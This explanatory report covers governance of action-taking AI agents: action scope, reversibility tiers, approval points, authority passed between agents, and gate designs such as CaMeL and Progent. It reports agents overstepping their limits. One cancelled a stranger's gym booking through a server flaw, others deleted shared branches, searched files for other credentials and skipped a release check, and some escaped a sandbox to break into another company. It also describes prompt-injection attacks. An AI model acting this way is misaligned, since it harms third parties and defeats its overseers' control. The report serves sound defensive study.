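# Governing AI agents that take actions: limits on scope, reversibility, human approval and trust between agents

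## What an acting agent is and how its actions go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to act on, an agent can itself send an email, change a database record or make a payment. Businesses use agents to write software and answer customers, and private users have them manage calendars and book restaurants. Governing an agent means deciding which actions it may take, ensuring its mistakes can be corrected, requiring checks before dangerous steps, and controlling the authority it uses and passes on.

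An incident in Australia involved each of these tasks. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that an AI assistant had altered bookings in a gym's system without approval. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency that advises the public on cyber security, issued a notice about the case (ASD, 2026). The events took place in April, according to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report. Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, wanted a place in an overbooked pilates class. He asked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running an agent from a chat app, to get him one, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. It also cancelled the first person's place on the waiting list, which moved Bird from fourth to third.

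Bird told the agent to put the person back on the waiting list, but it could not. According to the agent's messages, which appear in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's server rejected requests to make a reservation or join a waiting list on another member's behalf, but did not apply the same check to cancellations.

Four questions about this episode apply to any agent. The first is what the agent was able to do. Bird had set it up to book classes, but it could also cancel anyone's booking, because a server outside his control accepted the request. The second is whether anyone could undo the action. An action is reversible if a person or program can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if only a further action can make up for the effect, as a refund does for a wrong charge, and irreversible if neither is possible. The cancellation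 was irreversible for the agent, but the gym's staff might have been able to restore the place by hand, so whether an action is reversible depends partly on who is trying to undo it.

An approval point is a place in the work where an action waits until a person allows it. Nobody approved the harmful cancellation, but the agent did stop for approval later, before a harmless action. When Bird asked it to report the flaw to the gym's software provider, it drafted an email and waited for his go-ahead before sending it. In making the cancellation, the agent also misused Bird's authority. As a member, he had the right to cancel his own bookings, and the agent acted as him to cancel somebody else's.

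### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In the gym case, the harness was OpenClaw and the model was Claude, and they came from different developers.

The process is a loop. The harness sends the model text containing standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and the results of any earlier steps. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a call might name a cancel command and give the identifier of a reservation. The harness runs the call, refuses it or holds it for approval. It then adds the outcome to the text, such as a confirmation, the contents of a file or an error message, and sends everything back to the model for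 its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness stops it.

Every effect therefore passes through the harness, and a rule in the harness's code applies no matter what the model writes. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because it only makes some outputs less likely. But the harness can lack the information needed to check an action. A request to cancel a stranger's reservation can look just like a request to cancel one's own, and only the gym's server had the records to tell them apart.

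A tool can also be another agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three simple designs for systems with several agents. In a sequential system, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor system, an orchestrator agent divides up the task and calls on subagents for the parts. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand work to one another as needed. Dividing the work has a safety advantage, because each agent can have a short list of tools suited to its own part. But a mistake by one agent can also affect later steps, as in IMDA's example of a supply chain where one agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order far too much or too little as a result.

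Authority also becomes harder to trace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of permissions in the company's coding agent, explains that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Every task therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent, even one that no person requested. The usual remedy is attenuation, the rule that authority can shrink but never grow as it passes from one agent to the next.

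### Action scope and autonomy

People often describe an agent as more or less "powerful", which runs two properties together. Action scope is the set of actions an agent is able to take, and its tools and its permissions on those tools fix that set. Autonomy is how far the agent decides its own steps without a person's involvement. It depends on whether the agent follows a detailed procedure or uses its own judgment, and on how often a person has to agree. IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

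| | Smaller action scope | Larger action scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features independently |

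The two mixed cases show why the distinction is useful. The agent that may read everything but write nothing can work unsupervised with little risk, because even its worst diagnosis leaves the files unchanged and the agent has no way to send them elsewhere. The safety of the agent with wide access and step-by-step approval depends on either the procedure or the attention of the person approving, who may miss something when busy.

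In IMDA's range, the agents with the narrowest scope have tools that work only inside a sandbox, an environment where an agent's actions cannot reach other systems. The agents with the widest scope are "computer use" agents, which operate a screen and browser as a person would. Nobody can list all their possible actions in advance. Bird's agent had a wide scope and a good deal of autonomy, and part of its scope came from a programming error at a company he had no dealings with. An owner who lists only the actions he intends will miss actions that such errors make possible.

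### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, with examples from an internal log of incidents. The log covers overeager behaviour most fully, meaning actions that are intended to help the user but go beyond what the user authorised. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another incident, a login error interrupted a task, and the agent began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking the user. When a software release failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Such actions are hard to catch because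 each is a plausible step towards the user's goal and involves no hostile reasoning that could be detected.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy or a colleague's branch as its own. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. In one case, a user with a program running on a shared group of computers told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. This could be seen as a wrong guess or as overeagerness, because the agent didn't ask which job the user meant.

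In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. This is possible because the model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between commands and information. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report with Cline, an AI coding assistant, under a title that resembled a performance complaint but contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then used further weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. An analysis that Krebs on Security (2026) quoted compared the result to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers had trusted Cline to act for them, and the compromised version passed that authority to a separate agent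 they had never chosen. A wide action scope makes this worse, because a hijacker can do whatever the owner lets the agent do. Security experts raised the same concern about OpenClaw with Fortune (2026), because users can configure it almost however they like.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic published the list, it said it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for misalignment before release.

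Bird's agent was probably overeager, though Bird's own role is disputed. The security researcher Florian Roth argued, as The Next Web reports, that Bird invited the trick by asking whether the agent could move him to first place when no legitimate feature existed for doing so. The order of events matters to this argument, and published accounts conflict. The Next Web reports that the agent cancelled the stranger's place before Bird asked about the list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) report that he asked first. Even if he did, he seems only to have asked a question. Anthropic's rules for reviewing its own agent's actions do not treat "can we fix this?" as permission, and by that standard nobody authorised the cancellation.

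The security firm Aikido later tried to reproduce the behaviour by building an imitation booking site with the same two flaws and holding ten conversations with the same model running in OpenClaw. According to TechRepublic, the agent got round the booking limit in nine of the ten, five times after the first message, and cancelled another user's reservation in two, although no researcher had told it to exploit anything. Ten runs on one artificial site cannot show how often this happens in general. The researchers had also left the model's extended reasoning switched off, and they expected that more reasoning would have led to more refusals. Still, two cancellations in ten runs make it hard to dismiss what happened to Bird as a one-off.

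Knowing the cause helps with prevention, since better training may reduce overeagerness, while screening what an agent reads helps against injection. The cause matters less when the agent is about to act, because Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, and a check on the action can work without knowing the motive. Any check, whether by a person or a second model, can err in two ways. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Lowering one usually raises the other. For example, a rule against all deletions would have saved the branches but also blocked a lot of routine cleanup.

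### Where the controls came from

Most of the controls on AI agents predate them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access its present task needs. They valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits a system that errs while trying to help. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for agents built on language models, including restricting an agent's available actions, requiring approval for the most serious ones, monitoring its activity automatically and keeping the ability to shut it down. Its hypothetical example was an assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan when its user wants ingredients for a Japanese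 cheesecake. Anthropic's framework for safe and trustworthy agents (August 2025) put human control first among its principles and cited the company's coding agent, which by default asked permission before changing anything.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledged that none of their practices covered attackers hijacking agents, and the Cline case shows how much that left out. They also worried that people who must approve many actions quickly would become a "rubber stamp", a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, especially after it has been reliable. Anthropic now reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the company also describes users who stop paying close attention, and it has begun to offer review by a second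 model in place of many of the prompts.

The 2023 paper also expressed doubt that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for the solution to a test they had been given, and that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards on hacking for the test. Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that its own agents were responsible.

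## Listing the agent's actions and rating their consequences

Applying least privilege requires knowing what an agent's task needs and what each permission allows. The PwC consultant Subbarayalu, in *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, writes that few organisations have deliberately worked this out. Doing so means listing the agent's actions and rating what each could lead to. Later decisions about permissions, reversibility and approval depend on both.

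### Making the list

The harness's settings are the place to start, because they name every tool the agent can call and the accounts those tools use. But tools don't match actions one-to-one. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out that a single connection to GitHub, where developers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and add its own code. Several search tools, on the other hand, may all do the same thing. They recommend listing capabilities, such as making business transactions, sending official communications or running code, because rules for each separate tool soon go out of date.

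A checklist helps catch omissions. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop of about 140 experts, contains two useful ones. One groups tools by what they let a model do, including easily forgotten actions such as logging in, making phone calls and calling other agents. The other sorts tools by their level of access (read-only, limited write or unrestricted write) and by whether they work in a trusted environment or an untrusted one, such as the open internet.

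The list should also include statements to outsiders, because a written confirmation can commit a company as much as a payment does. Subbarayalu describes an agent at an unnamed insurer that was authorised only to read and summarise product information, but confirmed in writing a policy feature the customer did not have. A human reviewer caught the error three weeks later.

An owner cannot list every action an agent could take through a browser or through a shell, which runs any command typed into it. The owner can still list the files the tool's account may change, the machines it can contact, the websites where it has a login and any passwords it could read. Anything not on the list gets the worst rating until someone has examined it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies this principle in software that sorts tool calls into five classes by how far a person could undo their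 effects. The software puts calls it does not recognise into the highest class. It puts a call in a lower class only if the call matches a specific harmless form, and the absence of an alarming word is not enough. For example, database commands that begin with SELECT normally only read data, but they can also call functions that change it.

Even a careful list of actions and their consequences would have missed the fault at Bird's gym, where the server accepted cancellations it should have refused, because only a test can find such a fault. IMDA advises anyone deploying OpenClaw to attempt forbidden actions beforehand and confirm that the restrictions work. Owners can do this on their own systems, but not freely on somebody else's.

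### Impact and likelihood

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). It gives five factors for each:

| | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | Domain and use | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, especially if it keeps them between sessions |
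| | Access to outside systems | Uses sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| | Scope of actions | Reads, with a few fixed tools | Writes, or operates any screen |
| | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
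| | Access to outside systems | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
| | Outside supplier | Runs on software built in-house | Comes from a vendor who discloses little |
| | System complexity | Works alone, in sequence | Hands work to and from other agents |

Access to outside systems appears under both headings because the agent can do damage through what it sends and can read content that contains an injection.

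Scope, reversibility and autonomy need separate ratings because they vary independently and call for different safeguards. An agent that can only pay bills has a narrow scope, but its one action may be irreversible. An agent with fifty tools for editing documents has a wide scope, but it can do little lasting damage to those documents if every old version is kept. Averaging the factors could give these two agents the same score, although the bill-paying agent needs a check before it acts and the editing agent mainly needs a reliable version history.

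In real use, the actions agents take most autonomously are not always the riskiest. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. Some of the calls may have come from simulations, which Anthropic could not always distinguish from real work. Averages also hide rare cases, such as irreversible actions, which appeared to make up only 0.8% of the calls.

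Severity also needs its own rating, separate from reversibility. An agent can't unsend a thank-you note, but that hardly matters. A shop can refund a customer it charged twice, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

### Why one command can have several ratings

An action's risk depends partly on its target. Deleting old branches is riskier on a shared server than on one's own machine, and an email's destination can decide its rating. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their highest class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it.

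An action's consequences also include what it triggers in other systems. If another program pays every approved invoice overnight, an agent that changes an invoice's status to "approved" is in effect making a payment, even though it has only made a small edit to a database. For older systems whose connections nobody has fully mapped, Subbarayalu suggests rating the agent by the riskiest system in the chain until someone has traced the chain.

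An action's rating can also change over time. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each tool call before the call runs. The program counts some actions as reversible only while a condition holds in the current data. For example, a payment that the bank will recall until five o'clock gets a worse rating from five onwards.

Whether an action is allowed may also depend on the company's rules. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave 12 models pairs of office tasks with the same goal and tools but different records. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in effect in one version and takes effect later in the other. Across all the tasks, the agents handled both versions correctly in 79.1% of paired runs. Depending on the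 model, they took a prohibited action in 0.9% to 37.3% of the runs where one was possible. GPT 6 Astra, which tied for the lowest rate, left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished. An entry such as "approve a payment" should therefore state the limit that applies and where the current figure is kept.

Ratings this detailed are hard to agree on. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and could compare 481 of them with labels that came with the tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The rating and the label differed for 118 tools. When Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. A review by one of the system's own designers can't establish which ratings were right. But some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen a change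 and who could restore the earlier state, so those assumptions are worth writing down beside each rating.

Huang and Zhou (2026) warn in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that grouping actions into coarse classes blocks safe actions, while very fine classes become a burden to maintain. A sensible compromise is to split an entry only where the two parts would need different controls.

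### Sorting actions into tiers at Dayos

IMDA's framework includes a worked case from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells agents for business software. Dayos replaced its own system for handling internal IT requests, or tickets, with an agent. The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Beforehand, the company scored every type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

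| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1:** low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution, which the user confirms or rejects, and closes the ticket without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| **2:** moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts in the bookkeeping system, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Investigates and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs |
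| **3:** high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. Dayos may reconsider some of these actions as safeguards improve |

The third scoring question is a useful addition to impact and likelihood, because an approval rule achieves little if no one has time to apply it. However, the categories overlap. "Access requests" are in Tier 1 and "permission modifications" in Tier 3, yet granting someone access usually means changing a permission. Calling a password reset "fully reversible" also overstates how much can be undone. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again but cannot take back what the impostor has read. Requiring the user's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

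Dayos supplied this account itself and uses the case in its marketing. In May, Dayos (2026) repeated the tiers and percentages in a press release that also listed the product's prices. In a June release, Dayos (2026) stated instead that the agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets, that is 36% of the total. None of the three accounts includes an error rate for any tier, so the case illustrates a method without showing how well it works.

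### Rating the person's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses a different kind of scale, with five levels named after the user's role. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

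*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the scope of an agent's actions. The level of autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of danger, since a person could be the approver for an agent that books meeting rooms or for one that moves money. The essay leaves open how an agent can reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Listing the agent's actions and rating their consequences answers much of that question in advance.

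With such a list, one agent can have different levels for different actions. Subbarayalu's example is a customer service agent that may read a record and draft a reply, but may only propose a payment and may not delete anything. A single level for the whole agent still helps in deciding how closely to examine a proposed system. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, gives agents at its lower levels a quick review and sends those at the highest level to its system architects.

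### An invented example: the invoice agent

In this invented example, a company's agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It reads each emailed invoice, compares it with the company's purchase orders, drafts a payment and pays it. It can also change a supplier's bank details, email suppliers and delete duplicate records. The table rates each of the seven actions by itself. The ratings are judgements about this company, and different banking or accounting software could change them.

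| Action | What it touches | Harm from one mistake | Can anyone undo it? | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read mail** | Shared inbox | Low | Nothing to undo | Hidden instructions in a message |
| **Read orders** | Purchase records | Low | Nothing to undo | Confidential prices in the orders |
| **Draft a payment** | One draft | Low | Reversible: delete the draft | Software that releases drafts automatically |
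| **Pay** | Company's bank account | High | Compensable if the recipient or bank returns the money, otherwise irreversible | Amount, recipient, current approval limit |
| **Change bank details** | One supplier's record | Medium | Reversible until a payment uses the new details | A payment due soon |
| **Email a supplier** | An outside person | Low for a routine query, high for a promise or a secret | Irreversible | Content and recipient |
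| **Delete a duplicate** | One invoice record | Medium | Reversible if the software keeps deleted records, otherwise irreversible | Whether it really is a duplicate |

The table doesn't include autonomy because the company has not yet decided how much to allow. That decision will depend partly on how often the agent acts. For example, if the agent paid 1,000 invoices a month and got one in 200 wrong (a hypothetical rate), it would make five wrong payments a month.

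A similar agent appears in *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether limits on authority still hold when several agents share the work. That agent may read the payment queue, look for anomalies and draft a batch of payments without approval. It needs the user's approval before it pays, emails confirmations or updates the ledger. It may never search the company's policy manual, which would be harmless but isn't part of the task.

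### When harmless actions add up

The table's weakness is that it rates each action separately. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an attack in which hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to replace a supplier's account number with an attacker's. The agent would read a message, edit one field and later pay a genuine invoice from a known supplier for the correct amount. Each step would look normal, but the money would go to the attacker.

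Seven actions make 49 ordered pairs, counting repeats, which is few enough to check by hand. Reading orders and then emailing a supplier could reveal a competitor's prices. Deleting a record and then making a payment could settle the same invoice twice if the record was the evidence of the earlier payment. Two payments of 40,000 could each pass a 50,000 limit that should block a single payment of 80,000. But there are 16,807 possible sequences of five actions, which is too many to check individually.

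An attacker can split a harmful goal into requests that each seem plausible, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes. *LPS-Bench* (2026) notes that a vague instruction from an honest user can also lead to unintended harm. Anthropic's reassuring averages do not rule out these risks, because the company had to score each tool call in isolation.

Agents have particular trouble with limits that apply to a running total. In a follow-up with six models, Zhao and Lin removed the records that would have shown whether an action was allowed. The agents took the action anyway in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the records clearly showed that they lacked permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 cases in which agents acted without the records. In three of those tasks, permission depended on how much data the company had already sent across borders, so an export could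 look acceptable by itself and still break the limit.

Kang and colleagues score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step, so reversible steps cannot offset an irreversible one. This method does not catch the altered bank details, because changing them and then paying scores no worse than paying alone. Accountants have long dealt with this problem by separating duties so that nobody controls a whole sensitive process. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents but quotes a warning that agents can defeat it by approving one another's requests. Other remedies restrict combinations of access. For example, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has a rule against giving one agent access to both a database and outside email.

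The company can rate actions by working backwards from a harm, such as money reaching the wrong account, and asking which actions could lead to it. IMDA recommends a related technique called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. Here, the data could move from an incoming email to the supplier's record and then to the bank. The rating for changing bank details therefore rises from medium to high, the same as for paying, even though the edit itself moves no money and takes a few seconds to reverse.

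## Limiting what the agent is able to do

An agent cannot misuse access it does not have. Once an organisation has rated an agent's actions, it can remove the access that the task does not need. It has six main kinds of limit to choose from:

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Withholding a tool** | Every use of that tool | The same effect through another tool, such as a shell |
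| **Read-only access** | Changes and deletions | Reading a secret and sending it out with another tool |
| **Narrow, short-lived credentials** | Use of the login elsewhere, or after the task ends | Misuse within the task |
| **Sandbox** | Effects on outside systems | Damage inside it, or escape through a flaw |
| **Network limits** | Contact with any machine not on a list | Leaks through a machine on the list |
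| **Caps on spending and rate** | Large totals and rapid repetition | Errors small enough to stay under the cap |

IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation. Taking away the search tool also removes one way for injected instructions to reach the agent. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions expire with the task or session, and that nobody be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent deleted data with a credential that allowed far more than its purpose required. Many current systems give each account a fixed set of permissions, which suits an employee with a stable job better than an agent whose needs change from task to task.

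Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, combines several of these limits in an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential for that month only. It lists the employee records the agent may use and sets a ceiling on the bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a stated margin. The agent works with reference codes and never sees salaries or account numbers, so an injected instruction can't extract them from the model. A protected area of the computer's hardware holds the real data and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The ceiling would not catch a swap of two employees' pay, since the total would stay the same. Terminal 3 itself supplied this account to IMDA and included no error rates.

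### Why limits belong outside the model

An instruction in the prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but still possible. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that withholding a tool removes every sequence of steps that uses it.

Better training narrows this gap, but Bhattarai and Vu argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) that training cannot close it. The markers that separate an owner's instructions from outside content are text, which an attacker can imitate. Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing database commands into web forms. Filters for suspicious words helped somewhat, but the reliable remedy was to send the command and the user's text separately. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that if a system distinguishes commands from data only by their content, some attack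 has a non-zero chance of fooling it. The same applies to a second model that screens the same text.

Their argument is about guarantees and does not predict how often attacks succeed. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a standard set of injections on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, and only 0.3% worked. That rate is low for accidental exposure, but less reassuring against an attacker who can send a thousand invoices and needs only one to succeed.

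IMDA recommends deterministic limits, which always produce the same result for the same request, and adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may work better. In one of its case studies, Stability Solutions, a company based in the US and Singapore, gives its customer-facing agent access only to a special set of data. This limit is less firm than it looks, because it depends on the judgement of the company's internal agents, which choose what goes into the set.

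If an agent can run code, its limits also have to be enforced where that code can't bypass them. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an agent could write a program that gets around checks built into its own software.

### A gate between proposing and executing

To enforce limits outside the model, an organisation needs a point that every action must pass through. Bhattarai and Vu call theirs the Command Gate. The model first proposes an action by choosing from a fixed list and filling in the details, such as "send email" with a recipient, subject and body. A conventional program, with no language model in it, then decides whether to allow the proposal. It applies written rules to facts such as whose session this is and how sensitive the data is. If the program allows the proposal, another trusted program makes the real tool call, so the model never makes it itself.

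In one example, an AI research assistant reads a PDF with a hidden instruction to email the user's private login key to an attacker. The model may follow the instruction and propose the email, but the gate blocks the email because the key is labeled "confidential" and nobody has released it in a separate, recorded step.

Under Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about the gate, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that the rules forbid. The theorem holds if the deciding program is correct, always gives the same answer to the same input, contains no language model and cannot be bypassed. This is close to being true by definition, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of conditions for engineers to verify.

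The theorem does not guarantee that the rules are right or that permitted actions are harmless. A person with permission to send email can still send something damaging, and so can their agent. A gate that allowed "cancel a booking" would have let Bird's agent cancel the stranger's place, unless a rule also checked that the booking was Bird's. Even correct rules can produce the wrong decision if the labels are inaccurate.

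Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for such a gate, including blocking fewer than 5% of harmless actions and reducing task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe published software that similarly separates proposals from execution, and they state that they offer no formal guarantee.

### An experiment with difficult customers

*Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate on an agent that sells goods. A language model wrote profiles of 50 troublesome buyers, ten each of five types: those who pleaded hardship to get an impossible price, tried to get the seller's bank details, tried to inject instructions, refused to say what they wanted, or wasted time. The seller opened at 180 and could not go below 90, the buyer could not go above 120, and each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

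The control layer could approve a proposed action, revise it, block it or refer it to a higher authority. It often revised prices, for example by raising an offer of 85 to 90. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the share of negotiations with at least one unsafe action fell from 88% to 0%, and the share that ended in a deal without breaking any rule rose from 12% to 96%. The seller's average reward fell by about a third, which the researchers attribute partly to losing the profits it had made by breaking the rules.

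A separate run shows which parts of the layer mattered:

| Control | Negotiations with a violation | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Reminders of the rules in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Blocking every violation | 0% | 62% |
| Full layer, which also revises offers | 0% | 94% |

The first two rows differ by only two negotiations, so the reminders probably did no harm, but they clearly did not help. Blocking alone was just as safe as the full layer but lost about a third of the deals, because a refusal left the seller without a usable offer.

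The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted an action as unsafe if it broke rules the layer was built to enforce, and the layer knew the seller's minimum price. A layer that works correctly should score 0% on such a test. The experiment does show that a capable model often breaks its rules under pressure, and that repairing a proposal can allow the task to be completed. It cannot show how the layer would handle a harm that no rule covers.

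The setting was also narrow, with synthetic buyers, one kind of negotiation and control over the seller only. The researchers did not test a buyer who works out the revision rule and holds every offer at 90. Automatic revision also does not suit every action. If an agent proposes to pay an invoice for 80,000 and the limit is 50,000, reducing the payment to 50,000 would create a new problem by leaving the invoice partly unpaid.

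### Limits based on the task and the source of data

The selling agent's rules were the same for every buyer, but an assistant that handles many kinds of request needs different permissions for each kind. Two designs from 2025 set these permissions differently.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed, limits an agent's actions according to the source of the data they use. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data and applies security rules before every tool call. If a user asks for an invoice to be paid, for example, a rule could let the amount come from the email but require the account number to come from the company's own records.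 An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the email.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each task its own policy. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Software then blocks anything the rules do not allow. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary to Alice on Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy.

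An attacker would also want a wider policy, so Progent treats widening a policy differently from narrowing it. A change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no tool call that the old one did not. Formally, *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of tool calls allowed by the current policy and *A(P′)* is the set allowed by the proposed one. A logic-solving program checks this condition, so a model under an attacker's influence cannot quietly widen its own permissions. Any expansion needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance. In the researchers' tests, 6% of policy changes were expansions.

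Both designs do well on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted prompt injections. Progent's developers report that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little loss of completed tasks, even when every expansion was approved automatically. On another benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

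Ma and colleagues independently compared ten defences on five models, using attacks adapted to each defence. With GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% against Progent. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 7 percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. This contradicts *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent.

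Defences may reduce task completion more when the work is less structured. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that every defence it tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced task completion, and that most kept successful attacks low by blocking too much. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival design, also reports severe over-blocking by most of the defences it compared, which included CaMeL and Progent. DRIFT has the same problem, since Ma and colleagues found that it lowered task completion by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

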